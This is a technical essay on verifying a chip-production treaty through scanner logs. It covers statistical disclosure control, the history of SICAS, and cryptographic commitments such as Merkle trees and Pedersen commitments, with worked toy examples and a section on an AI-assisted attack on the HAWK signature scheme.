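Long reporting periods also delay the discovery of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VIII* gives states 90 days after the end of each year to declare that year's activities, so production in early January can go undeclared for almost 15 months. If a scanner treaty used the same timetable, the example fab could print about 1.5 million finished wafers before its first yearly report was due. That might be enough time for a country planning to stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. If reports were due 30 days after the end of each quarter, the longest delay would be about four months.

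The convention partly makes up for its slow timetable with forecasts. At least 60 days before the year begins, states declare the activities they expect at their plants, and they declare any further planned activity at least five days before it starts. Chipmakers would probably resist forecasts more than reports on past activity, since a forecast shows how much demand they expect.

Quarterly reporting looks like a reasonable compromise for scanners. A quarter is short enough to limit stockpiling, and listed chipmakers already publish results every quarter. The right level of aggregation is harder to choose. The inspectorate needs figures by fab, because it inspects fabs. Firm or country totals seem safer for figures that other states or companies will see, but only if enough firms contribute to them.

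### Totals that cover too few firms

Suppose three firms in a country make 60, 30 and 10 million passes, and the inspectorate publishes the total of 100 million. The second firm can subtract its own 30 million and learn that the largest firm made at most 70 million, which is only 17% more than the true figure.

Statistical offices have the same problem when they publish company turnover by region and industry. SDCTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a guide to protecting such tables, recommends the p% rule. Let X be the total, x1 the largest contribution and x2 the second largest. The total is unsafe to publish if

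X − x1 − x2 < (p/100) × x1

The left side is the amount by which the second-largest firm would overestimate the largest firm's figure. The rule requires this error to be at least p per cent of that figure. In the example, the error is 10 million, or 16.7 per cent of the largest firm's 60 million, so an office would publish the total if it had set p at 15 but not if it had set p at 20.

The calculation focuses on the second-largest firm because, if no firms pool their data, it can make the closest estimate of the largest firm's figure. A rule that checks only the largest firm's size can therefore approve a total that reveals too much. SDCTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 in which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. The largest firm contributes only half the total, but the second-largest can subtract its own figure from the total and estimate the largest firm's to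 within 2%.

The attack is stronger when firms work together. If the firms with 30 and 10 million passes shared their figures, they could calculate the largest firm's figure exactly. ASML might not need a partner, since it already receives status reports from several customers' machines.

SDCTools also requires an office to keep p secret, and the three-firm example shows why. Suppose everyone knows that p is 15. The second firm can then infer that the inspectorate published the total only because the firm's estimate of 70 million exceeds the largest firm's figure by at least 15%. That figure is therefore at most 70 million / 1.15, or 60.9 million, which reduces the second firm's overestimate from 17% to less than 2%. Keeping p secret would be awkward in a treaty, since the parties will want to know the rule for withholding figures from them.

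So few companies use EUV scanners that a national total may not protect them. The map of existing and announced EUV fabs in Maas and colleagues' 2023 presentation shows only two chipmakers in South Korea (Samsung and SK Hynix) and two in Taiwan (TSMC and Micron). When there are only two contributors, each can subtract its own passes from the total to get the other's exactly. Statistical offices normally withhold any total with fewer than three contributors, so by that practice neither country's total would be published.

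A world total would have more contributors, but one of them might be too large for the total to hide its figure. If the biggest firm made 90 of every 100 passes and the next made 6, the second firm could estimate the first's passes to within about 4% by subtracting its own from the total. TSMC's share of all EUV passes is probably lower than its share of AI chips, because memory makers use EUV too. An inspectorate would still have to run the test on real figures before publishing a total.

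### What happened to the industry's own totals

Chipmakers once ran a voluntary scheme much like this, called Semiconductor International Capacity Statistics (SICAS). It began in 1994 with the support of five industry associations and had 27 members by 2009.

As SICAS (2009) explained in a Japanese press release, each member reported its capacity and actual wafer starts every quarter to outside data collectors. A central collector combined the returns into world totals, and everyone except the collectors, including the members, could see only those totals. Members reported average wafers per week, left out production they had contracted out and calculated capacity as if a fab ran day and night all year. For the second quarter of 2009, SICAS put world capacity for integrated circuits at about 1.9 million wafers a week, in 8-inch equivalents, with 77.8% of it in use.

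The published totals were too detailed. SICAS split its main category of chips into eight groups by how fine the manufacturing process was, and gave a separate figure for foundries, the companies that make chips to other firms' designs. TSMC and UMC were the two largest foundries, so either could subtract its own wafers from the foundry figure and learn something about the other.

Both left in 2011, along with the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya. According to EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012), TSMC said it regarded detailed capacity figures, such as those for each process generation, as trade secrets, though it was still willing to publish its overall utilization. UMC left after TSMC because it would have been the only Taiwanese foundry in the survey, and its spokesman said the results would have reflected "a data pool of one".

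SICAS shut down as a result. One analyst told EE Times that its coverage had dropped from 88% of world capacity in the 1990s to 70% just before the Taiwanese firms left and 57% afterwards. SICAS announced in its last report, for the end of 2011, that it was being discontinued. Three years later, Design & Reuse wrote that no reliable figures for global capacity had existed since.

Confidential collection can work for less sensitive data. SEMI describes a similar arrangement for sales of chipmaking equipment and materials, in which an independent financial firm receives the companies' figures and passes on only summaries. Cryptography could produce the total without any collector seeing the individual figures, but that would not have helped TSMC, which objected to the level of detail in the results.

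A treaty has one advantage over SICAS, which is that a chipmaker can't resign from it. But only advanced processes use EUV, so a firm's number of EUV passes comes close to revealing its advanced capacity, the kind of detail that TSMC refused to keep supplying even for world totals. False returns are also a greater risk under a treaty than they were in SICAS, whose members had joined to learn about their market and gained little by falsifying the data.

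### Subtracting one report from another

A total can pass the p% rule and still reveal a secret through differencing, which means subtracting one total from another. SDCTools describes an industry with total production of 56,600 and three branches. The statistical office withholds one branch's figure but publishes the other two, 47,600 and 8,002, so the missing figure must be 998. To prevent this, the office must also withhold a second branch's figure. Publishing a country's total under a treaty, along with the totals for all but one of its fabs, would likewise reveal the last fab's total.

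The same subtraction also works on successive reports. By Maas and colleagues' count, chipmakers had exposed 111 million wafers on ASML's EUV machines by the end of 2022 and 124 million three months later, so the world's EUV output for that quarter was 13 million passes. ASML had shipped between 181 and 190 of the machines by then, which gives roughly 70,000 passes per machine for the quarter, or 280,000 a year. Some machines would still have been in installation or research use, but the example fab, with 1.2 million passes per scanner on faster machines, is clearly very busy.

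These totals were safe to publish because they covered all of ASML's EUV customers. The company's figure of more than 400,000 wafers on High NA machines covers fewer customers, but it reveals little because it is a single rounded number for the machines' whole history. If ASML published an updated figure every quarter, a chipmaker with High NA machines could subtract the previous figure and its own wafers for that quarter to see how fast the other users were progressing.

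Rolling totals look smoother than quarterly ones but hide less than they seem to. Suppose a treaty requires a new 12-month total every quarter. Subtracting the old total from the new one gives the difference between the latest quarter and the same quarter a year before. For a new fab that earlier quarter is zero, so in its first year each subtraction gives the latest quarter's full output. Anyone who keeps those results can work out the output of every later quarter.

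Totals can also reveal one contributor's figures when the list of contributors changes. If the example fab adds a scanner and its yearly total rises from 24 million to 25.2 million passes while the other machines stay as busy as before, the new scanner made 1.2 million passes. A firm that leaves a reporting scheme can expose its figures in the same way. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) warned that the departure of the Taiwanese firms had made most SICAS figures impossible to compare with earlier quarters. The drop also gave a useful estimate of those firms' capacity.

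Correcting a total can also reveal information about a single fab. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022), guidance from the body that runs the chemical weapons treaty, tells states that amend a plant's past declaration to consider whether the national total needs amending too. This helps keep totals accurate, but if only one fab corrected its scanner figures and the inspectorate reissued the country's total, the difference between the old and new totals would equal that fab's correction.

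The inspectorate can prevent most of this by fixing the groups and periods in advance, never publishing overlapping periods, and holding corrections until the next regular report. It should also test each new total against everything it has already published and what the companies publish themselves.

### Why random noise doesn't fit

A more general defence against subtraction is to add a small random number to each published figure. Differential privacy is a formal standard for the protection this gives. A method is differentially private with parameter ε if changing any one record changes the probability of any published result by at most a factor of e^ε. A simple total meets this standard if the noise is drawn from a Laplace distribution centred on zero with scale Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that changing one record can change the total. The standard deviation of the noise is about 1.4 times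 its scale.

The Census Bureau used methods of this kind for the 2020 US census. They suit a census because it has to protect individual households and its users mostly want statistics about large groups. A chipmaker wants to hide much more than one record. At ε = 1, a common textbook value, hiding a single lot record in the example fab's total means hiding at most 25 passes, and the typical error is only about 35 passes. An error that small hides nothing a rival would care about. Hiding one scanner's work for the year means hiding 1.2 million passes, and the typical error grows to 1.7 million, enough for 85,000 finished wafers.

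With that much noise, an inspectorate couldn't enforce a cap. If the limit were 25 million passes and a fab had made 24 million, the published figure would exceed the limit about 22% of the time. A fab that had made 26 million would appear to comply just as often.

Noise also makes the reports inconsistent. Four noisy quarters won't add up to a noisy year, and passes will no longer match finished chips, so any discrepancy can be blamed on the noise. If the chipmaker adds the noise itself, it can choose a convenient value and call it random. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, a 2025 study of invariant-preserving differential privacy, examines versions that keep certain census totals exact. But in a scanner report, the chipmaker would like to blur the same total that the treaty needs to keep exact.

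Each additional figure published from the same records weakens the protection further. *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File* (2023) explains that the Census Bureau's system tracks cumulative privacy loss across its publications. An inspectorate that released quarterly, yearly and corrected figures from the same lot records would have to track this loss too, and add more noise to each figure to keep the total within a fixed limit.

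Figures for the general public could still include noise, as long as the inspectorate works from exact figures. The census methods also suggest giving less detail about smaller groups, which would work without any noise. The algorithm in *SafeTab-H* (2025) can release only the total number of households for a small population group and the full tables for a large one. A scanner treaty could similarly report only "within the cap" for a country with two chipmakers and give a figure for a group with ten.

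### Tolerances and bands

An inspectorate will want to allow for some discrepancies, because honest figures from different sources rarely agree. When Design & Reuse divided TSMC's and UMC's wafer shipments by their stated capacity, the result exceeded 100% in some quarters, probably because the figures differed in definition and timing.

But a tolerance also lets a chipmaker hide some production. In the example fab, 5% of 24 million passes is 1.2 million, which is one scanner's work for a year. A chipmaker could run that scanner all year without reporting any of its passes and stay within the tolerance. At 20 passes per wafer, 60 chips per wafer and 80% yield, the scanner would produce 60,000 finished wafers and about 2.9 million working chips.

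The scanner's own count needs no margin for error, because passes can be counted exactly. The inspectorate should allow a margin only when comparing that count with outside evidence, such as wafer deliveries or finished chips. It should also carry discrepancies forward instead of starting afresh each quarter. Independent honest errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so their sum over 16 quarters is typically only four times a single quarter's error, while a fab that hides the same amount every quarter builds up a discrepancy 16 times that amount.

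Rounding leaves much less room for cheating than a 5% tolerance. The OPCW has states declare quantities of the listed chemicals to three significant figures. Under that rule, the example fab would report 24.0 million passes, and the true figure could be at most 50,000 passes higher or lower, which is equivalent to about 2,500 finished wafers. This rounding does little to hide utilization, but it stops outsiders from finding very small changes by subtraction.

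The chemical weapons treaty also uses much broader bands, and the way it uses them is instructive. It sorts the chemicals it lists into three schedules by the risk they pose and the extent of their ordinary use. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in large quantities. A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of one in a year has to declare it, but for the amount it only chooses a range:

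| Band | Yearly production of the chemical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30 to 200 tonnes |
| 2 | 200 to 1,000 tonnes |
| 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes |
| 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 tonnes |
| 5 | Above 100,000 tonnes |

Other states can request a list of the declared sites, but the Chemical Weapons Convention does not require the list to include the range. The same rules require a figure, not a range, for the total quantity each country produces. According to the OPCW handbook, this national figure needs no information about individual companies. This protects companies well in a country with many producers, but it would do little for the two EUV users in South Korea.

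Bands this wide work because inspectors mainly need to know which sites to visit. Their particular aim at these sites is to verify that no Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous kind, are present, not to enforce a production limit. Sites that make more than 200 tonnes are open to inspection, and the first band ends at 200 tonnes, so the band alone shows whether a site qualifies. The UK government's *Annual past electronic declaration for Schedule 3 Chemicals* (2025) shows that the thresholds of 30 and 200 tonnes are still in force. For plants that make other organic chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part IX*, generally has just three bands, the highest starting at 10,000 tonnes.

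For the riskier Schedule 2 chemicals, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Verification Annex, Part VII* requires each declared site to state the total amount it produced, and inspectors check whether production is consistent with the declaration. They couldn't do that if sites reported only a range spanning a factor of ten.

A production cap on chips is closer to the Schedule 2 case. If a scanner treaty copied the Schedule 3 bands and put the example fab in a band of 10 to 100 million passes, the fab could quadruple its output without changing its report. The inspectorate should instead receive the exact number of passes for each fab and quarter, with EUV and DUV passes counted separately. Other states could receive a broad band and a statement that the fab stayed within its cap.

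Even those two answers can be combined to estimate utilization. A state that knew the example fab had 20 scanners, had made between 10 and 30 million passes and was under a cap of 25 million could work out that its utilization was between about 25% and 62%. That range is too wide to be much use to a customer negotiating a price. But when a fab moves into a higher band, outsiders learn that its output has just crossed the edge. There should therefore be few band edges, placed only where crossing one changes the fab's duties under the treaty.

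## Sealing the detailed records with commitments

When inspectors ask to see one of the detailed records behind a total, they have to know that the chipmaker hasn't rewritten it. So each day the chipmaker reduces its scanner log to a short code, called a commitment, and sends the inspectorate only the code. Nobody can read the log from the code, but if the chipmaker later shows an inspector one entry, the inspector can check that the entry was already in the log when the code arrived.

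### Hash functions

The code comes from a hash function, a public calculation that turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, an American standard, always produces 256 bits, whether the input is one wafer count or a year of logs. The same input always gives the same output, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to run the calculation backwards.

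To commit to a value m, the chipmaker picks a random number r and computes

C = H(r ‖ m)

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. The chipmaker sends C and keeps r and m secret. To open the commitment, it reveals both, and anyone can then repeat the calculation and compare the result with C.

A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that nobody can work out m from C, and binding, meaning that the chipmaker can't open C as a different value. To break the binding, a cheat would need a collision, which is two inputs with the same hash. Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) say in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that finding one by brute force takes about 2^(n/2) attempts for a hash of n bits. For SHA-256 that is 2^128 attempts, which would take more than 10 trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

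### Why every field needs its own salt

Hashing a value without the random number doesn't hide the value if outsiders can guess it. Ed Felten explained the problem in a 2012 blog post for the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, using Social Security numbers as an example. Only a billion such numbers are possible, so a laptop can hash them all and find the match in less time than it takes to fetch a cup of coffee. FTC staff repeated the warning in 2024.

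A scanner's dose is much easier to guess. If a rival knows that doses lie between 20 and 60 mJ/cm² and that the log gives them to one decimal place, there are only 401 possible values. Assuming Felten's coffee takes five minutes, his laptop tries about three million hashes a second and would find the dose in roughly a ten-thousandth of a second. A wafer count usually has only 25 possible values. Even without guessing, a rival could tell when two lots had the same dose, because their hashes would match.

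The random number, which cryptographers call a salt, prevents this. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens* (Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, 2025), an internet standard for digital credentials, uses the same method so that people can prove their address, say, without revealing their date of birth. It recommends at least 128 random bits for each salt. A rival would then have to try each of the 401 doses with 2^128 salts.

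The chipmaker has to keep each salt secret until it opens the field. Password systems, by contrast, usually store the salt unencrypted next to the hash. When a reader of the FTC post pointed this out, Felten agreed that "salt" was the wrong word and that the method needs a protected secret.

Each field in a lot record needs its own salt, so that opening the wafer count doesn't help an inspector find the dose. If the fields shared a salt, the chipmaker would have to reveal it to open the wafer count, and an inspector who also had the hash of the dose could then find the dose in at most 401 guesses.

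### From one field to a daily code

The chipmaker could seal a day's log in four steps:

1. For each field of each lot record, the fab's software draws a new salt and hashes it together with the value.
2. It joins the field hashes of one record in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until a single hash remains. This is the record's code, and the structure beneath it is a Merkle tree.
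3. At the end of the day, it combines all the record codes in the same way. The last remaining hash is the root of the day's tree.
4. It hashes the root together with the code it sent the day before, signs the result and sends it to the inspectorate.

The last step chains the days together:

today's code = H(yesterday's code ‖ today's root)

Chaining is useful even though the inspectorate already holds all the earlier codes, because it makes the latest code depend on every earlier one. If several states keep copies, they can confirm that they all hold the same history by comparing only the latest code, and a corrupt official at the inspectorate couldn't replace a single day's code unnoticed.

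*PrivaDE* (2025), a design for marketplaces where people trade data, includes two precautions that a treaty should copy. Every hash begins with a tag that marks it as covering either a value or a pair of hashes, so nobody can present one as the other. The hash of each value also includes the value's position. Otherwise, a chipmaker that recorded a 20 in another field might later present it as the wafer count.

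### Opening one wafer count

A small example has four lot records with four fields each. These are the fields of the third record:

| Field | Value | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 1003 | h1 = H(s1 ‖ 1003) |
| Wafer count | 25 | h2 = H(s2 ‖ 25) |
| Dose, mJ/cm² | 31.5 | h3 = H(s3 ‖ 31.5) |
| Finish time | 14:07 | h4 = H(s4 ‖ 14:07) |

The salts are s1 to s4, and the example leaves out the tags and positions. The code for this record is

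R3 = H( H(h1 ‖ h2) ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4) )

The other three records have codes R1, R2 and R4, and the root for the day is

root = H( H(R1 ‖ R2) ‖ H(R3 ‖ R4) )

An inspector asks for the wafer count in the third record. The chipmaker sends the number 25, the salt s2 and four hashes: h1, H(h3 ‖ h4), R4 and H(R1 ‖ R2). The inspector hashes s2 with 25 to get h2, then hashes h1 with h2. Hashing that result with H(h3 ‖ h4) gives R3. The inspector hashes R3 with R4, then hashes the result with H(R1 ‖ R2) to get the root. Finally, the inspector hashes the root with the previous day's code and checks that the result equals the code the chipmaker sent that evening.

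If the chipmaker had claimed 24 wafers, the first hash and every hash after it would have been different. The inspector learns nothing about the dose, because it contributes only to H(h3 ‖ h4), and two secret salts protect that hash.

The method also works at the scale of a real fab. The example fab produces about 2,630 lot records on an average day, but it would produce 4,416 if all 20 scanners ran nonstop at full speed. A Merkle tree's capacity doubles with each level, so the smallest tree that could hold the busiest day's records has 13 levels and room for 8,192 records. If each record had 16 fields, the tree would need four more levels, for a total of 17. To open one field, the chipmaker would send the value, its salt and 17 hashes (544 bytes).

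The tree should have 8,192 places every day, even if the fab needs only a third of them. If it shrank on quiet days, the chipmaker would send fewer hashes when opening a field, and the inspector could tell how busy the fab had been. The chipmaker can fill unused places with salted commitments to "no record", which look the same from outside as real ones. Fett and colleagues allow decoy hashes in credentials for much the same reason.

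### Two designs from nuclear arms control

The closest models for such a scheme are proposals for verifying nuclear weapons. Two of these let a state commit to secret data early and reveal it piece by piece, though no treaty uses either yet.

Philippe and colleagues had talks between the United States and North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the outset, but North Korea would see such a list as a set of targets if the talks collapsed. Under their proposal, North Korea would seal the full list on the first day and hand over only the root, which would fit on a piece of paper. As the talks progressed, it would reveal the sites one at a time, and inspectors would visit each one.

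The design also covers sites that North Korea might leave off the list. It lays a grid of 151,200 points over the country and gives each point its own place in the tree. For most points, that place contains a commitment that no site is there. If the United States suspected a hidden site, it would name the coordinates, and North Korea would open the commitment for that point. Either the site was on the list all along, or North Korea had committed to there being no site, in which case inspectors would go and look.

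A scanner log could also use fixed places, with one per scanner for every five minutes of the day. Each place would contain either the record of a lot that started then or a commitment that none did. For 20 scanners that makes 5,760 places, which fit into the tree of 8,192. A full lot takes about six and a half minutes, so no scanner would start two full lots in the same interval, though short test lots would need a separate rule. If an inspector had reason to think scanner 7 was printing at 3 a.m. during declared maintenance, the chipmaker could open the places for that hour without revealing the rest of its maintenance schedule.

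Philippe and colleagues also seal each site in layers. The outer layer describes the site in general terms and contains a second commitment, to the numbers of warheads and missiles there. The state opens this second commitment only shortly before an inspection. A lot record could likewise keep the lot number and wafer count in one branch and the dose, focus and corrections in another, so that routine openings never reveal the second branch.

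A list of sites changes slowly, but a fab produces new records all day. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) describes a design better suited to frequent updates. Each warhead has a "passport" with an entry for every event in its life, such as a move, a repair or its dismantling. An entry has fields for the time, place, operation, staff and parts, and each field has its own salt. The owner builds a Merkle tree over the fields and immediately sends the root to the other country. At agreed intervals, the other country picks some entries and asks to see specific fields in them. The US State Department saw a prototype of the system in 2023.

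Each entry also contains the root of the warhead's previous entry as a hidden field, so the other country can't tell which entries belong to the same warhead until the owner opens this link. Lot records could link to the same scanner's previous record in the same way. An inspector could then follow a scanner's history backwards, and a deleted record would break the chain.

The system also handles unusual events. If a blizzard delays a train carrying a warhead beyond the permitted travel time, the owner flags the new entry as an exception and reveals the reason. Scanner logs will contain honest mistakes, such as a wrong count after a software crash. The chipmaker can't edit a sealed record, so it would have to add a correction that refers to the old record and explain it to the inspectorate.

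It would be a mistake to copy the use of a separate code for every lot, because the inspectorate could count the codes. On an average day it would receive 2,630 codes and could calculate an output of about 65,750 passes, which is much more detailed than the quarterly total it needs. A single daily code hides the number of lots but gives the chipmaker up to a day to alter records before sealing them. An hourly code would reduce that to an hour. If each scanner has one place in the tree for every five minutes, 20 scanners need 240 places an hour, so a tree with 256 places would be large enough.

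In both schemes, opened fields can also reveal closed ones. Perry and Zhukov point out that if an opened entry shows a warhead's location and an operation other than transport, the warhead must have been in the same place at the previous entry. In a scanner log, the wafer count and the start and finish times would reveal the dose of a single layer, much as total passes and hours reveal the average dose. The rules for opening records should therefore not let an inspector see all three for the same lot.

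### What sealing would cost a fab

Perry and Zhukov tested their commitments on a rented cloud computer. Sealing one entry took 157 milliseconds on average and produced a 79-byte root. For 10,000 entries a day over 30 years, they estimate that the receiving country would have to store 22.3 GB, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. That figure includes up to 140 bytes per entry for the answer the country would receive if it asked to see part of that entry.

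The example fab's 2,630 lot records a day are about a quarter of that load. At the same speed, one computer would seal them in seven minutes. If the chipmaker sent a code for every lot, the inspectorate would need about 5.9 GB of storage for 30 years of codes and answers. If it sent one code a day, the codes for those 30 years would take up less than a megabyte. Zero-knowledge proofs about the sealed data take far more computing time than sealing it.

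The chipmaker must keep the full log and the salts. Perry and Zhukov save space by calculating every salt from one secret key, but a fab has little reason to do so. With 16 fields per record, the example fab would need about 15 million salts a year, or some 250 MB. A thief who stole the secret key could recreate all of them, and would then need only a few hundred guesses to find any dose whose hash had become known.

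### Combining two states' hash functions

Chinese officials might worry that American agencies know of a secret weakness in SHA-256, and American officials might have the same worry about SM3, the Chinese standard. Perry and Zhukov faced this problem with the United States and Russia. Their solution is to run both countries' functions on the same data and join the results:

H(x) = H_US(x) ‖ H_RU(x)

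To forge a record, a cheat would need two inputs that collide under both functions at once, so finding collisions in only one function would not be enough. Dodis, Ferguson and colleagues (2023), in *Random Oracle Combiners*, consider two parties who each trust only their own hash function, and confirm that joining the outputs gives collision resistance as long as either function has it.

Joining the outputs doesn't protect secrecy in the same way. The combined code contains the full output of each function, so if either leaked something about its input, the other wouldn't help. Perry and Zhukov write that a weakness in one function doesn't affect overall security, which is true of forgery but not of secrecy. Philippe and colleagues suggest a more elaborate combination that keeps each required property as long as at least one function has it.

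A leak of this kind seems unlikely in a published function that experts around the world have studied. But the chipmaker's own secrets are at risk, so it would probably ask for the stronger version. Running two functions instead of one adds almost no time to sealing, though it makes zero-knowledge proofs slower.

### The attack on HAWK

A scanner treaty might last for decades, and its cryptography could fail sooner. Both the hash functions and the signatures are at risk, because the chipmaker signs each daily code. If outsiders learned to forge the chipmaker's signature, they could send false codes in its name, and the chipmaker could disown a genuine code by claiming it was forged.

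HAWK, a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, was a candidate to become an American standard. It had survived two years of expert review when the AI company Anthropic published an attack on it on July 28, 2026. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), its model Claude Mythos Preview found and verified the attack in about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. The researcher who occasionally guided the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography.

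The attack halves the effective size of HAWK's keys. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, it cuts the expected work of recovering a key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that the model recovered usable keys for two test cases within hours on one server. It also reports that a separate team used another AI model, GPT-5.6, to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew the scheme the next day, according to The Hacker News (2026).

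Nobody was relying on HAWK yet, and its larger keys are still impractical to attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a human reached similar results later the same week. The AI may therefore have sped up the discovery only slightly. But a treaty that had adopted HAWK would have needed larger keys or a new signature scheme at short notice.

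Hash functions have held up better so far. SHA-256 scrambles its input in 64 steps, and researchers test it by attacking versions with fewer steps. In *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) note that the record had stood at 31 steps since 2013 and present a theoretical attack on 37. In *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) produced the first practical collisions for 35 steps. The full function is still well out of reach, though the record has moved more this year than in the previous twelve years.

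AI could speed this up. Anthropic also reports small improvements (less than tenfold) in attacks on two other hash functions. Schneier on Security's *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) describes a benchmark for such work built by academics and Anthropic researchers, who expect that AI attacks may soon match the best published ones and sometimes beat them.

A treaty should therefore let its parties replace a hash function or signature scheme without renegotiating the main text. A technical annex could list the approved ones, and each daily code could include a label showing which were used. If a hash function began to look weak, the chipmaker would reseal its old logs with a stronger one, as Philippe and colleagues propose for site declarations. The inspectorate would then have to check that the new codes cover the same records as the old.

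The chipmaker would have to do this early. If someone found a new way of finding collisions, the inspectorate could no longer trust new codes from the weak function, since the chipmaker might have prepared two versions of the log with the same code. The chipmaker wouldn't necessarily be able to alter an old log, because it would need a second log that matched a code it had already sent, which is harder than finding any two logs with the same code.

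New codes can't restore secrecy if a hash function starts to leak, because outsiders may have kept the old ones. Daily codes limit the damage because, even with two hash functions, each code is only 64 bytes long and can't contain the details of 2,630 lot records, so nobody could reconstruct the log from it. If the chipmaker had sent a separate code for every field, a broken hash function might expose every field.

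### False records

A commitment prevents undetected changes to a record after it is sealed, but it doesn't show that the record was accurate to begin with. Suppose the chipmaker's software lowers every wafer count by one before sealing the log. Over a year, the example fab would hide 960,000 passes, enough for 48,000 finished wafers, and every sealed record would still open correctly.

Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that any such system depends on accurate data. Theirs would draw on the databases that the United States and Russia already use to track their warheads. Perry and Zhukov argue that both countries have good reasons to keep these databases accurate, because a wrong entry could mean a lost warhead and foreign satellites might expose a false entry.

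That argument is weaker for a fab, partly because satellites can't count wafers. Engineers need an accurate log to trace faults, but the chipmaker could keep one for them and seal an altered copy for the inspectorate.

The chipmaker might also refuse to open a record or say it has lost the salt, without which the inspectorate can't check the value. The treaty should count a record that the chipmaker can't open as a violation unless a backup exists, for instance in joint escrow.

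Sealing makes lies harder to maintain. A chipmaker that lies has to choose its false numbers on the day it seals the records, before it knows which ones inspectors will sample or what evidence will turn up later. If a supplier's invoices show six months later that the fab received more blank wafers than its log accounts for, the chipmaker can't change the log to match.

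## Proving a total without opening the records

The chipmaker could prove its yearly total by opening the wafer count in all 960,000 lot records for the inspectorate to add up, but that would reveal the size of every batch the fab ran. With a different kind of commitment, the inspectorate can add up the counts while they stay sealed.

### Commitments that add up

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen published the method in 1991. To commit to a wafer count m, the chipmaker picks a random blinding value r and computes

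C = g^m · h^r

Here g and h are fixed public numbers. All the arithmetic is modulo a prime p, which means dividing each result by p and keeping the remainder. If the inspectorate multiplies two commitments, the exponents add:

(g^m1 · h^r1) × (g^m2 · h^r2) = g^(m1 + m2) · h^(r1 + r2)

The product is a commitment to the sum of the two counts, and its blinding value is the sum of the two blinding values.

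A toy case with p = 23, g = 4 and h = 9 is small enough to work by hand. The powers of 4 and of 9 modulo 23 repeat every 11 steps, so exponents wrap around like the hours on an 11-hour clock.

| | Count m | Blinding r | 4^m | 9^r | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lot 1 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 8 | 13 |
| Lot 2 | 3 | 4 | 18 | 6 | 16 |
| Both lots | 5 | 9 | 12 | 2 | 1 |

The inspectorate holds only 13 and 16. Their product is 208, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. The chipmaker then declares a total of 5 with a blinding value of 9, and the inspectorate checks that 4^5 × 9^9 also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23. It never learns that the lots held 2 and 3 wafers.

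Real commitments need much larger numbers. *Performance Analysis of Secure and Private Billing Protocols for Smart Metering* uses a prime p of at least 2,048 bits and exponents that wrap around at a 256-bit number instead of at 11.

This commitment hides the count more strongly than a hash commitment does. For every count from 0 to 10, exactly one blinding value produces the commitment 13, so an outsider can learn nothing about the count from the 13, even with unlimited computing power. This should reassure a chipmaker worried that someone will decode its records in 2050.

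The binding is weaker because it holds only if nobody knows which power of g equals h. In the toy case 4^8 = 9, and a chipmaker who knows this can open 13 as either 2 wafers with blinding value 5 or 3 wafers with blinding value 9. With full-size numbers, nobody can find that power today, but a large quantum computer could. Whoever chooses g and h might also know it from the start, so the treaty's parties should derive both numbers from a public text with a hash function.

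In the example fab, each of the 5,760 five-minute places in a day's log would get its own Pedersen commitment. Places where no lot started would get a commitment to zero, so the length of the list wouldn't reveal the number of lots. The chipmaker could keep these commitments in a small hash tree whose root goes into the daily code. At the end of the quarter, it would send the inspectorate all of the roughly 525,000 commitments, the declared total and the summed blinding values. The inspectorate would rebuild the roots and check them against the daily codes, then multiply the commitments and check that the product matches the declared total and summed blinding values. If an inspector later opened a lot record, its wafer count would have to match the Pedersen commitment for that place.

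### How one false record could hide a year's work

Because exponents wrap around, a chipmaker could cheat with a negative number. On the toy clock of 11 hours, 10 acts as minus 1. Suppose the chipmaker adds a third record with a count of 10. The entries then sum to 15, which equals 4 on this clock, so the chipmaker can declare 4 passes instead of 5 and the multiplication will still match the declared total.

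At full size, one record containing the wrap-around number minus 1.2 million would cancel a year of a scanner's passes, and its commitment would look like any other.

A range proof prevents this. The chipmaker proves that each hidden count lies between, say, 0 and 25 without revealing it. It can do this by writing the count in binary and committing to each digit separately. If counts could go only up to 3, two digits would be enough. The inspectorate would square the commitment to the upper digit, multiply it by the commitment to the lower one and check that the result equals the commitment to the count. As long as each digit is 0 or 1, the count can't be more than 3. A limit of 25 takes five digits, which can reach 31, so the chipmaker does the same for 25 minus the count to rule out 26 through 31.

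It still has to prove that each digit is 0 or 1. If the digit is 0, its commitment C is a pure power of h, and if the digit is 1, C divided by g is. So the chipmaker needs to show that it knows an exponent r without revealing r. This is a small zero-knowledge proof. Here it is for the commitment C = 9^5 = 8 in the toy group, where r is 5:

1. The chipmaker picks a random k, here 3, and sends a = 9^3 = 16.
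2. The inspectorate replies with a random challenge c, here 2.
3. The chipmaker sends s = k + c × r = 13, which is 2 on the clock of 11.
4. The inspectorate checks that 9^s equals a × C^c. Both sides give 12.

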